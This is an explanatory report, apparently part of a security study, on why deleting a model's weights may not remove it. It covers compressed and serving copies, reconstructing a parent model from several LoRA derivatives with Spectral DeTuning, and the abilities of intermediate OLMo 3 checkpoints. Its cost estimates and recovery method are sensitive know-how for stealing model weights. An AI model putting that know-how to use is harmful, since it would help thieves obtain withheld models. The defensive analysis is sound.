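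By April 2025 Hugging Face listed 25 fine-tuned models, 13 adapters and 14 newly quantized versions descended from this conversion. It also listed 50 merges, models that combine the conversion's weights with those of others, although 152334H's licence forbade merging without permission. One descendant, ShinojiResearch's *Senku-70B-Full*, scored 77.2 percent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The conversion had scored between 67.7 and 70.4 percent, depending on the test settings. Different settings may explain part of that gap, but the fine-tuning clearly worked.

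If Mistral had deleted all its own files for this model the day after the leak, the public would still have had everything that leaked.

### How much ability survives at 8 and 4 bits

A rough calculation puts the typical rounding error at about 0.6 percent of the size of a typical weight at 8 bits, 10 percent at 4 bits and 21 percent at 3 bits, assuming the weights in a group of 128 follow a bell curve. Better methods than plain rounding reduce the damage by choosing the spacing more carefully or by protecting the most important weights.

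The largest set of tests fits this pattern. *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* (2026) summarises more than 500,000 evaluations by Kurtic and colleagues on Meta's Llama 3.1 models of 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. An 8-bit floating-point format caused no measurable loss of accuracy at any size. 8-bit integers reduced accuracy by 1 to 3 percent, and 4-bit weights often did as well as the 8-bit versions. At 4 bits, the weights of the 70-billion-parameter model shrink from 140 GB to 35 GB and fit on a single chip.

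Models that reason at length before answering are a harder test, since an early mistake can make the later steps wrong too. Liu and colleagues compressed several such models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, and tested them on problems in mathematics, science and programming. With the best methods, compressing the weights to 4 bits typically lowered scores by about one percentage point or less. The smallest model's average score was 48.7 percent before compression, 47.4 percent at 4 bits, and 38.1 percent at 3 bits with the better of two methods.

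Two of their other findings matter for a withheld frontier model. Compression lowered scores up to four times as much on the hardest problems as on the easy ones, and it harmed a model trained with reinforcement learning more than models trained on another model's answers. *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (2026) likewise reports that scores on general questions barely change at 4 bits, while scores on difficult reasoning fall more. Even so, most of the reasoning losses in Alibaba's 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model were under 4 points. Someone who checks a compressed copy only with general questions will probably think it is closer to the original than it is.

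Compression harms larger models less, which benefits a thief who has only a compressed copy. *AAAC* (2026) measures the harm with perplexity, which expresses a model's uncertainty as the number of equally likely tokens it is in effect choosing among. Plain rounding to 4 bits raised perplexity by 5.7 percent for a Qwen3.5 model with 2 billion parameters and by 1.6 percent for one with 27 billion. A better method reduced these increases to 3.1 and 0.8 percent. *Towards Green AI* (2026) also finds that compression affects larger models less and suggests that their weights contain more redundancy.

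The compression method sometimes matters more than the number of bits. In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026), Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters answered 95.3 percent of questions correctly at full precision and 92.1 percent at 4 bits, but only 65.1 percent with one 8-bit method. A related model fell from 94.8 to 11.2 percent at 8 bits. An 8-bit code can hold far more detail than a 4-bit one, so the losses probably came from how that method handled the numbers. The same file might do much better with different software, so an old 8-bit copy that performs badly isn't necessarily harmless.

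*Benchmarking Post-Training Quantization of Large Language Models under Microscaling Floating Point Formats* (2026) reports worse results for a 7-billion-parameter model. With 4-bit weights, the model kept 95 to 97 percent of its original accuracy, depending on the method, and the benchmark rates anything below 97 percent as risky. That rating is meant for companies that want to serve customers, and a thief would be glad to have a model that was 95 percent as accurate. All of these tests use short questions or single problems, so it is still unknown how well compressed models do on long tasks, where small losses add up.

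For deletion purposes, it seems right to treat an 8-bit copy as the model itself and a 4-bit copy as very nearly the same, especially if the model is large.

### Compression below two bits

Companies rarely go much below 4 bits, because they need a file that runs quickly and works well as it is. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) asked in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* how far compression could go if someone was willing to unpack the file slowly and repair the result with a little training.

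Their method stores patterns of several weights at a time. For example, it could divide a layer into groups of eight weights and find 256 patterns that together match all the groups reasonably well. The file then needs only the list of patterns and, for each group, the number of the closest one. A number from 0 to 255 takes 8 bits, which is 1 bit per weight. Because several weights share a code, a file can even use less than one bit per weight, which would be impossible if every weight had its own code. Repeating the process on the remaining errors improves the match but uses more bits.

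Brown and colleagues tested two older Qwen models. They unpacked each model, then gave it a fixed amount of further training. As a control, they gave the same training to models with random weights.

| Version | Qwen2-1.5B: bits per weight | MMLU score | Qwen2-7B: bits per weight | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 16 | 56.5 | 16 | 70.5 |
| Lightest compression | 2.03 | 55.5 | 3.01 | 65.5 |
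| Medium compression | 1.15 | 54.9 | 2.26 | 61.2 |
| Heaviest compression | 0.58 | 48.4 | 1.52 | 48.5 |
| Random weights | – | 25.6 | – | 27.4 |

At 1.15 bits, the smaller model lost only 1.6 points after further training on 1 billion tokens, roughly 0.01 percent of its 7 trillion pre-training tokens. The random model stayed at about the level of guessing, so the knowledge must have survived in the compressed file, which was about a fourteenth of the original size, rather than come from the extra training. RAND assumed compression to a tenth, or 1.6 bits per weight for a 16-bit model. For this one small model, that slightly underestimated the possible compression, which made the defender's position look better than it was.

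However, a model can evidently keep most of its MMLU accuracy while becoming noticeably worse at predicting text. On ordinary web text, the smaller model's perplexity was about 27 before compression, 28 at 2.03 bits and 40 at 1.15 bits. Both compressed versions received the same training afterwards, so the jump from 28 to 40 comes from the heavier compression.

The larger model did much worse. At 1.52 bits it scored 48.5 on MMLU, against 70.5 uncompressed, a loss of 22 points and about half of its advantage over guessing. But it got only 50 million tokens of repair training, a twentieth of what the smaller model got. More training might have closed much of the gap, or the smaller model's result might not carry over to the larger one. The experiment can't show which, because both the model and the amount of training changed. At 3 bits the new method did no better than the existing one it was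 compared with.

Brown and colleagues also suggest that Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters might shrink to 0.1 bits per weight, or 1/160 of its size, which would be less than a gigabyte. Their evidence is that the compressed weights stayed close to the originals, as measured by the average squared difference. They did not fully test what the compressed model could still do.

Weight error is a poor substitute for such a test. If the weights are small, replacing them all with zero also gives a small squared error, but the resulting model does nothing. Information theory also casts doubt on the figure of 1/160. If weights were independent random draws from a bell curve, 0.1 bits per weight could capture at most 13 percent of their variation with any method. Real weights aren't fully random, so the limit doesn't strictly apply, but they would need a great deal of hidden regularity to beat it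 by much. The figure shouldn't go into a security plan as fact until someone unpacks such a file and tests the model.

Brown and colleagues tried training a model so that its weights would be harder to compress, but this made compression only 3 to 10 percent more costly. Developers are better off assuming that any copy of a large model could be much smaller than the original. At 1.15 bits per weight, the hypothetical model with 400 billion parameters would fit in a 57.5 GB file, which the company would miss if it searched its storage for files of several hundred gigabytes.

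### Where serving copies sit and who can delete them

A widely used model runs on many machines at once. Suppose a developer serves the invented model from 300 servers, each with a full copy in its chips' memory. There are probably about as many copies on the servers' own disks, since loading from a local disk saves time after a restart. If the developer owns the machines and has a complete list of them, it can stop them and erase every copy without anyone else's consent, though the job is tedious.

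A developer that rents machines can delete its files from them, but the cloud company controls the physical drives and any backups it makes of them. If the cloud company runs the model as its own service, it also has a copy of the weights that only its staff can delete. Two companies may have the weights even when they haven't been published, as OpenAI's 2023 statement about Microsoft suggests.

The best-documented copy on a government network is at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico. In January 2025 the laboratory and OpenAI announced an agreement to install one of the company's reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at the site. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the US National Laboratories* names Microsoft as a partner and says researchers from three national laboratories would share the model. Venado had moved to a classified network and was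 running OpenAI's o3 by 28 August (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025).

The Vox report *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (Keating, 2026) describes an OpenAI representative arriving at the laboratory in May 2025 with armed security and locked metal briefcases that held the weights. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* quotes the passage at length. The briefcases protected the weights well on the way in, but the laboratory's announcement does not mention any terms for removing them.

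OpenAI presumably can't log in to a classified network remotely. To delete o3 from Venado, it would have to ask the laboratory to do it or send someone with clearance. Either way, it would have to rely on the laboratory's word about any other copies. The laboratory may also have reasons to refuse. Keating quotes an official there who was surprised by how quickly people came to depend on the model.

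| Where the copy sits | Can the developer delete it alone? | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own servers | Yes | Finding every machine and local disk |
| Rented servers that the developer runs | Mostly | The host controls the drives and its own backups |
| A cloud company's own AI service | No | The host has to act and confirm |
| A customer's premises | No | Staff may have made further copies |
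| A government's classified network | No | Access, secrecy and the agency's own needs |
| Public download sites | No | Strangers hold the copies |

People who can use a model through an outside company do not necessarily have its weights. In 2026 a small group of users on the chat service Discord reportedly gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had offered only to selected companies. Landymore, writing for Futurism, cites a Bloomberg report and a statement from Anthropic that it was investigating possible access through a vendor's environment. The reports describe use of a running model. If that is all the group had, shutting off the vendor's access would end that use, and deleting the weights would leave the group with only the answers it had saved. By contrast, the customer's employee who leaked Mistral's model had the file itself.

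A developer can keep some control by sending hosts only encrypted weights and releasing the key from its own servers each time the model starts. By withholding the key, the developer could prevent the model from starting again, but could not stop a copy that was already running or one that an administrator had saved unencrypted. This method also would not work on a network with no connection to the developer, such as Venado's, unless the laboratory held the key as well.

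Another precaution is to mark each host's copy differently. Brown and colleagues hid a 128-bit label in one layer of a model and could still read it without error after a short round of fine-tuning, although they did not test it against someone trying to remove it. Such a mark helps identify who leaked a copy, but it doesn't recall the copy or stop anyone from using it. People built many models on Mistral's leaked file even though it was watermarked.

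Deletion is easiest to arrange before the developer gives the weights to a host. A contract can require the host to keep a list of copies, erase them on request within a fixed number of days, and let an inspector check. A developer that thinks it might one day have to delete a model would do better to let customers use it only through the developer's own servers.

### What each copy is worth to a thief

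The insider can recover the model at no cost from an ordinary serving copy, or from an 8-bit or 4-bit copy if a small loss of accuracy is acceptable. For the invented model, the 4-bit copy is more useful than the full-size copy because only the 4-bit copy fits on the insider's one server. Mistral's leaked model needed even less hardware. One user in the Hugging Face discussion reported running it on a rented server without AI chips for $30 a month and getting answers to short queries in under a minute.

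A copy at 1 or 2 bits per weight is much less useful to the insider. Brown and colleagues measured all their scores after repair training, which the insider can't do for a model of this size with one server.

The rival can do that training. It can also convert a 4-bit copy to 16 bits and train it briefly to repair the rounding errors, as the users of miqu did on a small scale. If the share of tokens that repaired Qwen2-1.5B also sufficed for the invented model, the rival would need about 2 billion tokens, or 0.014 percent of the original training compute, and its 10,000 chips would finish in about 21 minutes. If the number of tokens had to grow in proportion to the model's size, it would need 267 billion, or 1.8 percent of the original compute, and would finish in just under two days. Nobody has published such a test on a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, and the poor result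 for Qwen2-7B is a reason to expect the higher figure or worse. Even at five times the higher figure, the rival would finish in under ten days, compared with 104 for the original run.

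## Fine-tuned derivatives: recovering Mistral 7B from its fine-tuned versions

Many of the files that survive a model's deletion are fine-tuned derivatives, versions of the model that were trained further. A customer may have trained one on its own documents, and the developer's staff may have trained another to write code. Each derivative has its own name, and none matches the deleted file's fingerprint. In 2024 three researchers at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem showed that a handful of derivatives can be enough to calculate the original model's weights almost exactly. One of their tests used Mistral 7B, a small public model from the company behind the leaked model miqu.

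A thief would often have no reason to recover the original model, because a single fine-tuned version with a full set of weights usually has most of the original's abilities.

### How far fine-tuning moves the weights

*Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (Altaf, 2026) compared seven public base models with the instruction-following versions made from them. Fine-tuning had changed the weights by 1 to 13 percent of their overall size. In one small OLMo 2 model, training on example answers changed the weights by 9.8 percent, and preference tuning and reinforcement learning then added less than half a percent each. In the released 16-bit files, 39 percent of the weights Altaf measured were identical before and after preference tuning, and 52 percent before and after reinforcement learning. A derivative made by a light final stage of training can therefore retain a large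 share of its parent's weights exactly.

Longer training changes a model's weights much more. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, the differences between the mathematics and coding models and their base models are about as large as the weights themselves, so these specialists are closer to new models that started from the base weights than to ordinary fine-tuned versions.

A small change to a model's weights can still greatly affect its performance. Altaf added random numbers to the weights of a small Qwen3 base model, matching the size of the change made by its real post-training. The model's score on school mathematics problems fell from 59.5 percent to between 4 and 6 percent, while the real change had raised it to 64.5 percent. The direction of a change therefore matters as well as its size, and a thief who wants to recover the parent model needs an estimate much closer to it than the derivative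 is.

### What fine-tuning damages

Narrow training can greatly reduce a model's general ability. In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), training on specialised tasks lowered general scores by 33.2 percentage points on average. One model acknowledged 99.6 percent of queries that were not about food before it was trained on nutrition, and only 10.7 percent afterwards.

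The training method seems to matter too. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on mathematics, applied to all the weights of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, cut its score in thinking mode (where it reasons at length before answering) from 0.458 to 0.222. A LoRA version and a distilled version stayed at about the original level. This is one project with a handful of runs, but it suggests that a LoRA derivative is a better starting point for recovery than one trained on all its weights.

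Other studies found milder losses. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) lists earlier results showing losses of about 2 and 10 percent on MMLU, with large differences between models. It also cites Kotha and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning mainly skews how a model identifies the task in a prompt and does not erase the underlying ability. If that holds generally, a little further training could bring back much of what looks lost. According to *CapTrack* (2026), most such studies test only a small fraction of the abilities that matter in practice, so the true damage could be larger or smaller than they report.

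Fine-tuning can remove behaviour the developer wanted to keep. Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, note that models often lose safety behaviour when people fine-tune them on harmless data. A customer's version for summarising contracts could therefore refuse fewer dangerous requests than the deleted model did. Abro and Tahir (2026), in *Spectral Unforgetting*, propose repairing a damaged derivative without retraining, but their method compares the derivative with its parent, so it can't be used once the parent is deleted.

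It is safest to assume that a derivative still has a dangerous skill unless someone has tried and failed to restore the skill with further training.

### Adapters stored apart from their parent

An adapter saved as a separate file contains the fine-tuning changes but none of the frozen weights. For example, opus-research's *Bernard* adapter makes OpenAI's public model gpt-oss-20b talk like an excitable hype man, and its instructions begin by loading gpt-oss-20b. If every copy of gpt-oss-20b were gone, the adapter could not generate any text.

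Developers can store the results of full fine-tuning in a similar way. *BitDelta* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) subtracted the parent's weights from the derivative's and kept only 1 bit per weight of the difference, without harming performance. For the invented model, each variant would take about 50 GB instead of 800. *Seeing Delta Parameters as JPEG Images* (2025) describes storing one full parent and a small file for each task. This arrangement suits a developer that may have to delete a model, because deleting the parent disables all the variants at once.

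The same arrangement is a problem on a customer's premises. *Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model* (2026) trained an adapter of 6 million numbers and used a hash to confirm that the parent's weights had not changed. A customer who runs a fine-tuned version in this form has an exact copy of the parent, perhaps without realising it.

If an adapter and the merged model made from it both survive, subtracting the adapter's change from the merged model also gives the parent back, apart from rounding. A developer that overlooks a merged model during deletion can still prevent this kind of recovery by deleting every copy of the matching adapter.

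### Calculating the parent from several derivatives

Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen (2024), in *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models*, assume that the thief has only merged LoRA derivatives, with no adapters and no parent. For each weight matrix,

derivative 1 = W + M₁, derivative 2 = W + M₂, and so on,

where W is the parent's matrix and each M is the change merged into it. W is the same every time. Each M has a low rank r, meaning that it is a sum of r simple patterns, each made by multiplying one column of numbers by one row.

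Singular value decomposition splits any matrix into patterns of this kind, ordered from strongest to weakest. Keeping the first r gives the closest possible matrix of rank r. The method, called Spectral DeTuning, starts from the average of all the derivatives as its first estimate of W and then repeats two steps:

- Subtract the current estimate of W from each derivative and keep the r strongest patterns in what remains. These are the estimated changes.
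- Subtract each estimated change from its derivative and average the results. This is the new estimate of W.

A parent model might have a 3 × 3 matrix with 10, 20 and 30 on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else. Three derivatives each have one number that is 3 higher than in the parent, which is a change of rank 1.

| | First number | Second number | Third number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derivative A | 13 | 20 | 30 |
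| Derivative B | 10 | 23 | 30 |
| Derivative C | 10 | 20 | 33 |
| Average | 11 | 21 | 31 |
| Estimate after one round | 10.33 | 20.33 | 30.33 |
| Estimate after two rounds | 10.11 | 20.11 | 30.11 |

Derivative A differs from the average by +2, −1 and −1. The method treats the strongest pattern, the +2, as A's change and subtracts it, which corrects A's first number from 13 to 11. B and C still have 10 there, so the new average is 10.33. Each round cuts the error to a third of its previous size. A majority vote would also solve this example, but it wouldn't work with a real adapter, which changes nearly every number in the matrix a little and so leaves no majority.

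### Why two derivatives are not enough

With only A and B, the averages of the first two numbers are 11.5 and 21.5. A then differs from the average by +1.5 and −1.5, and neither pattern is stronger. This tie reflects a real ambiguity, since the parent's numbers could be 10 and 20 or 13 and 23. In the second case, A's second number and B's first number are both 3 too low. Allowing for the numbers off the diagonal, infinitely many other parents also fit.

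The size of this ambiguity follows from a short calculation, which is not in the paper. A matrix with d rows, k columns and rank r has r(d + k − r) free numbers, so the two unknown changes have twice that many between them. Comparing the derivatives reveals only the difference between the changes, which normally has rank 2r and so 2r(d + k − 2r) free numbers. What stays unknown is

2r(d + k − r) − 2r(d + k − 2r) = 2r²

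If each of two derivatives changes a 768 × 768 matrix by a matrix of rank 16, the possible parents of that matrix form a family with 48,640 − 48,128 = 512 dimensions. At rank 64 the family has 8,192 dimensions, however large the matrix is.

A third derivative is enough to identify the parent if the three changes have no directions in common and the matrix is big enough to hold them all. The difference between derivatives 1 and 2 contains only directions from changes 1 and 2, and the difference between derivatives 1 and 3 contains only directions from changes 1 and 3. Any direction found in both differences therefore belongs to change 1. Once these directions are known, only one parent fits all three derivatives.

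That is true in exact arithmetic, but in practice the files contain rounding errors, the alternating steps can converge slowly, and the changes overlap. Altaf measured the overlap between the strongest directions in pairs of full fine-tuning runs, on a scale where 1 means identical. Pairs trained on similar data scored 0.26 to 0.51, and pairs trained on different data scored 0.12 to 0.22. Random directions would score 0.02 to 0.04.

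### The tests on Stable Diffusion and Mistral 7B

For each test, Horwitz and colleagues assembled 15 derivatives of a public model, ran the method on random selections from them, and repeated this ten times. The derivatives of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator, were adapters made by users of Civitai, a public exchange for such files. The researchers made the Mistral 7B derivatives themselves. They trained each one on a random 80 percent of the same data, first on example answers and then with preference tuning. They also tested the method on a small image classifier.

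The table gives the base-10 logarithm of the average squared error in the weights, so a decrease of 1 means the squared error is ten times smaller.

| Parent | Derivatives used | Adapter rank | One derivative as it is | Plain average | Spectral DeTuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | 5 | 16 | −4.6 | −5.2 | −15.9 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 5 | 32 | −6.9 | −7.5 | −17.8 |
| Mistral 7B, example answers | 12 | 64 | −8.7 | −9.3 | −16.5 |
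| Mistral 7B, preference tuning | 8 | 64 | −9.9 | −10.8 | −22.1 |

For the Mistral models trained on example answers, plain averaging left a typical error of about 0.00002 per weight. Spectral DeTuning made that error about 4,000 times smaller. Recovering Mistral 7B took under five minutes on a cluster of desktop graphics cards and didn't require training data or running the model.

The recovered models also behaved like the originals. Images from the recovered Stable Diffusion were almost indistinguishable from the parent's, scoring 0.009 on a measure of visual difference, compared with 0.482 for plain averaging. This is the most convincing result, because people unconnected to the research made the adapters for their own purposes. The Mistral results were less consistent. With 12 derivatives, the similarity between the recovered model's text and the parent's varied widely across the ten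 selections, so some recoveries were presumably much worse than others. With the preference-tuned versions, the text matched well only once the researchers used 8 derivatives.

The Mistral test was also easier than it sounds because its adapters changed only the attention matrices, which contain about 1.3 billion of the model's 7.2 billion weights. The other 82 percent were the same in every derivative and could be read from any one file. Errors this small are possible only if the merged files were more precise than bf16, which would add an error of up to 0.00003 to a weight near 0.01. Derivatives in bf16 would probably give a slightly less exact copy of the parent. Horwitz and colleagues did not test compressed derivatives.

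### Where the method fails

The method needs more derivatives when their rank is higher. When the researchers raised the rank from 16 to 32 on the image classifier without adding derivatives, the error in one set of runs went from −13.5 to −4.8, about as bad as using one fine-tuned model unchanged. Mixed ranks were less of a problem. Six Stable Diffusion adapters with ranks from 8 to 100 still gave an error of −14.5, and the method correctly identified unknown ranks in hundreds of combinations.

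The method does not work on full fine-tuning, where the change to the weights is not low-rank. In Altaf's tests on a small Qwen2.5 model, the strongest direction held 4.2 percent of the squared change, compared with 0.6 percent for random numbers, but it took 54 percent of all directions to account for 90 percent of it. Removing a few of the strongest directions would therefore leave most of the change. Horwitz and colleagues call full fine-tuning probably the hardest case and leave it unsolved, and no one seems to have published a solution since. Approximating the base model is easier. According to VentureBeat's *This researcher turned OpenAI's open weights model gpt-oss-20b into a non-reasoning base*, Morris trained gpt-oss-20b into something resembling its base version, though the weights are not the original ones.

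All the tests used models with at most about 7 billion parameters. The method treats each matrix separately, so there is no obvious reason for it to fail on a larger model, but no one has shown that it works on one.

### Defences since 2024

In 2024 Horwitz and colleagues knew of no defence. *LoREnc* (Ahn, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) tests one for models that run on customers' phones. Before handing out a model, the developer removes the four strongest patterns from each protected weight matrix. Authorized adapters supply the missing patterns, and part of each adapter stays in protected hardware. Someone who copies only the stored files gets meaningless output from the parent model, and Spectral DeTuning's error stays high however many adapters they collect.

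Ahn and colleagues also tried to repair the stripped image model by further training. Its score for matching images to captions had fallen from 0.267 to 0.118, and one pass over 100,000 examples raised it to 0.231. That recovered about three quarters of the loss, though they describe the result as far below the original. A rival developer could use much more data. They claim only practical resistance, not a mathematical guarantee, and the scheme depends on the hardware keeping its keys secret.

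Earlier schemes for disguising weights have a poor record. *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes* (2025) reports breaking one at a computing cost of at most $0.22. *On the Vulnerability of Parameter-Level Defenses to Model Merging* (2026) defeats the scrambling of derivatives by using their public parent as a reference. Deleting an unpublished parent removes that reference, unless a similar enough unscrambled derivative survives to replace it. None of these defences protects merged derivatives that customers already have.

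### A deleted model with customer, internal and government variants

Suppose the developer has deleted the invented model, but a bank, the developer's own coding team and a government agency each have a merged LoRA version. Anyone who obtained all three could in principle calculate the deleted weights, and a few more versions would make the calculation practical. However, each version is already a working model with most of the parent's abilities, so deleting two of the three would prevent the exact calculation but leave the main danger in place.

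The exact calculation matters most when the original model could do something that every variant has lost. A developer might withhold the original and release only versions with safety training merged in. If the developer used LoRA for that training, someone could calculate the withheld original from the variants together. Horwitz and colleagues chose their example with this scenario in mind, though in 2024 they knew of no model family released that way. Full fine-tuning would have prevented the calculation, but each variant would still contain much of what was needed to rebuild the original.

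The agency's version may be on a network that the developer can't reach. The deletion then removes only the capabilities that version lacks, so the developer should test the version for the dangerous skill before handing it over.

It is easier to find all of a model's descendants before its weights are deleted. Altaf compared the weights of released models with those of their supposed parents. Ordinary derivatives had similarity scores of at least 0.99, where 0 means unrelated, but one OLMo 2 model scored 0.00 against the main published version of its base. A checkpoint published in a different branch scored 0.995 and was evidently the real parent. A developer that relied only on file names and labels could also misidentify a model's parent in its own archive.

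After the deletion, the developer can still compare the weights of the surviving fine-tuned versions to check whether they share a parent. The difference between two merged LoRA derivatives of the same parent has a low rank, and Horwitz and colleagues used this to identify a derivative of Stable Diffusion 1.4 in a group of derivatives of version 1.5. The test would miss full fine-tunes.

*Ghost in the Transformer* (2025) proposes keeping a fingerprint made from the strengths of the main patterns in a model's weights, which fine-tuning is supposed to leave unchanged. Nobody could rebuild the weights from this fingerprint, because it leaves out the patterns themselves. The evidence that it survives fine-tuning is mixed. *Pretraining Induces a Reusable Spectral Basis for Downstream Task Adaptation* (2026) finds that the directions of the main patterns stay largely the same, but *Weight Spectra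 Induced Efficient Model Adaptation* (2025) finds that fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Llama model consistently increased the largest strengths. A developer should test the fingerprint on its own derivatives before deleting the parent model.

### Recovery cost from derivatives

| What survives | Insider with one server | Rival with 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Separate adapters only | Nothing usable | Full cost of a new model |
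| One derivative with full weights | Most of the ability, at no cost | The same, and it can train away some of the damage |
| A merged derivative and its own adapter | The parent, by subtraction | The same |
| Enough merged LoRA derivatives | Probably the parent, almost exactly | The same |

The insider can't retrain a model of this size but could run Spectral DeTuning, which works through one matrix at a time. With 12 derivatives of rank 64 and a thousand rounds, the method would take roughly 10 million operations per weight. For the invented model, that comes to 4 × 10¹⁸ operations, about one ten-millionth of the original training compute. At the speed assumed earlier, the insider's eight chips would finish in about 20 minutes, but several hours is more likely because the method needs more precise arithmetic than training does. Collecting the files would be harder, since 12 derivatives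 take up 9.6 TB and may belong to 12 different owners.

The rival needs the exact parent less, because it can train one derivative further. If training on 50 billion tokens repaired the damage, recovery would take the 0.33 percent worked out earlier, or about eight hours on the rival's cluster. The 50 billion figure is a guess, and a specialized model that had moved as far from its parent as the Qwen2.5 ones might need many more tokens.

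## Earlier versions of the same model: the published stages of OLMo 3

Deleting a finished model often leaves earlier versions of it on the disk, from half-trained checkpoints to a version that lacks only the last round of post-training. Companies rarely reveal how capable these versions are, but in late 2025 the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) published test scores for each stage of OLMo 3, along with the checkpoints, data and code.

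### What each stage added

*Olmo 3* reports how long each stage of the 32-billion-parameter model's training took and how many Nvidia H100 chips it used. Pre-training took 9.5 days on 512 chips and then 35 days on 1,024, or about 40,700 chip-days. Midtraining is Ai2's name for the shorter stage on selected data. In the table, the mathematics score averages three tests and the code score averages seven.

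| Version after | Tokens in this stage | Chip-days | Mathematics | Code | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 5.5 trillion | 40,700 | 48.4 | 29.8 | 71.7 |
| Midtraining (two runs, merged) | 200 billion | 1,540 | 69.7 | 39.7 | 76.9 |
| Long documents | 100 billion | 1,020 | 61.4 | 39.7 | 76.2 |

Midtraining added 21 points in mathematics using 4 percent of the chip time of pre-training, or about 14 points per 1,000 chip-days compared with 1.2 for pre-training. On the MMLU exam, counting only points above the 25 percent expected from guessing, midtraining added 3.4 points per 1,000 chip-days and pre-training added 1.1. These ratios overstate midtraining's efficiency, because its gains depended on what pre-training had already put into the weights.

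The long-document stage lowered the mathematics score by 8 points but raised the number of tokens the model could handle at once from 8,192 to 65,536. If mathematics were the dangerous skill, the most dangerous of these three files would be the middle one, which an order to delete "the final base model" would not cover.

Ai2 scored the post-trained versions on different tests, so the next table doesn't continue the first. AIME 2025 consists of 30 competition math problems, LiveCodeBench tests programming, and IFBench tests whether a model follows precise instructions. The safety score is Ai2's own summary of how well the model handles harmful requests.

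| Version after | Chip-days | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | IFBench | MMLU | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example answers | 1,540 | 66.2 | 75.8 | 37.0 | 85.3 | 64.8 |
| Preference tuning | 48 per run | 70.7 | 81.9 | 34.4 | 85.2 | 65.3 |
| Reinforcement learning, first release | 1,120 | 72.5 | 83.5 | 47.6 | 85.4 | 68.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, extended | 4,700 | 78.1 | 83.3 | 68.1 | 86.4 | 83.6 |

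The chip-days for the first release assume a single run on 224 chips, the number Ai2 used for the extension. Scores were still rising when Ai2 stopped the extended run at 2,300 steps because it ran out of computing time.

The largest improvement came before the table's first row. On MATH, a widely used set of mathematics problems, the base model scored about 43 percent and the version trained on example answers scored 95.6 percent. The test settings differed, and the later version could write up to 32,768 tokens before answering, but these differences alone are unlikely to explain the gap. The 1,540 chip-days cover four trial runs, two of which Ai2 merged. They exclude the work of producing the 2.25 million examples, because other companies' models had written much of the reasoning in them. Anyone can now download those examples, so a thief with a base model would not have to pay to produce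 them either.

The gain from reinforcement learning depends on the version it starts from. Ai2 also made a version of the same base model that answers without long reasoning. It scored 8.2 on AIME 2025 after training on example answers, 23.3 after preference tuning and 57.9 after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning added 35 points to this version's score and only 7 to the reasoning version's. A developer therefore can't assume that a checkpoint from before reinforcement learning is either nearly complete or nearly useless.

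The safety scores are more worrying for a developer. The version after preference tuning scored almost the same as the final one on MMLU but 18 points lower on safety, so a thief who took it would get most of the final model's ability with fewer refusals.

All the stages in the two tables cost about $2.4 million at $2 per chip-hour, the rate Ai2 uses for its estimates. Someone who already had the pre-training checkpoint would pay about $480,000 for the rest.

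### Why a checkpoint from the middle of a run looks weak

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. A high rate makes fast progress, but each batch of text pulls the weights in a slightly different direction, so they keep jumping around the best values. Developers therefore lower the rate towards the end of training, and the weights settle near them.

In a simplified example, a single weight has a best value of 0.500, and the error is the squared distance from that value. At a high learning rate, six snapshots might record the weight as 0.53, 0.46, 0.51, 0.48, 0.54 and 0.47. Their average error is 0.0009. Training has clearly brought the weight close to its best value, but none of the snapshots is very good.

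For plain gradient steps in a bowl-shaped valley, a standard approximation gives the size of this effect:

extra error ≈ learning rate × variance of the gradient noise / 4

Cutting the learning rate to a tenth cuts the extra error to a tenth, usually within a small number of steps. Large models follow this rule only loosely, but their scores tend to rise quickly when the rate falls. Someone who tests a checkpoint saved before the learning rate decays will therefore underestimate how well a thief could make it perform.

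In 2024 many developers began to treat learning-rate decay as a separate short phase. Training for MiniCPM, a family of small Chinese models, kept the rate constant for most of the run and lowered it over roughly the last tenth of the tokens. Ai2's previous 7-billion-parameter model, OLMo 2, was pre-trained on 4 trillion tokens, then trained on another 50 billion while the rate fell to zero. During that second phase, its mathematics score rose from 12.7 to about 41 and its MMLU score from 59.8 to about 63.

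Ai2 also switched to better data in that phase. Its experiments with the smaller OLMo 3 model make it possible to roughly separate the effects of the two changes. After pre-training, that model scored 23.5 in mathematics. After a midtraining run of 100 billion tokens without any mathematics, code or worked reasoning, it scored 27.5. After a run of the same length on the final data mix instead, it scored 57.3, so nearly all of the gain in mathematics came from the data. On science questions the two runs scored almost the same, 66.3 and 66.4, up from 64.0. The comparison is approximate because the experiments started from somewhat earlier checkpoints.

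The larger OLMo 3 model's weights had also partly settled by its pre-training checkpoint, because the learning rate had fallen to about a tenth of its peak. Test scores from a checkpoint trained at a constant high rate would probably understate its ability more.

### Averaging checkpoints instead of lowering the rate

Averaging the six snapshots of the single weight gives 0.498 and reduces the error from 0.0009 to about 0.000003, because the jumps in different directions cancel out. This requires no training. Averaging also works on whole models, though less perfectly.

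The arithmetic explains why an average resembles a decay. Suppose a run starts from weights M₀ and then makes four changes, D₁ to D₄, saving a checkpoint after each. The average of the four checkpoints is

M₀ + D₁ + ¾ D₂ + ½ D₃ + ¼ D₄

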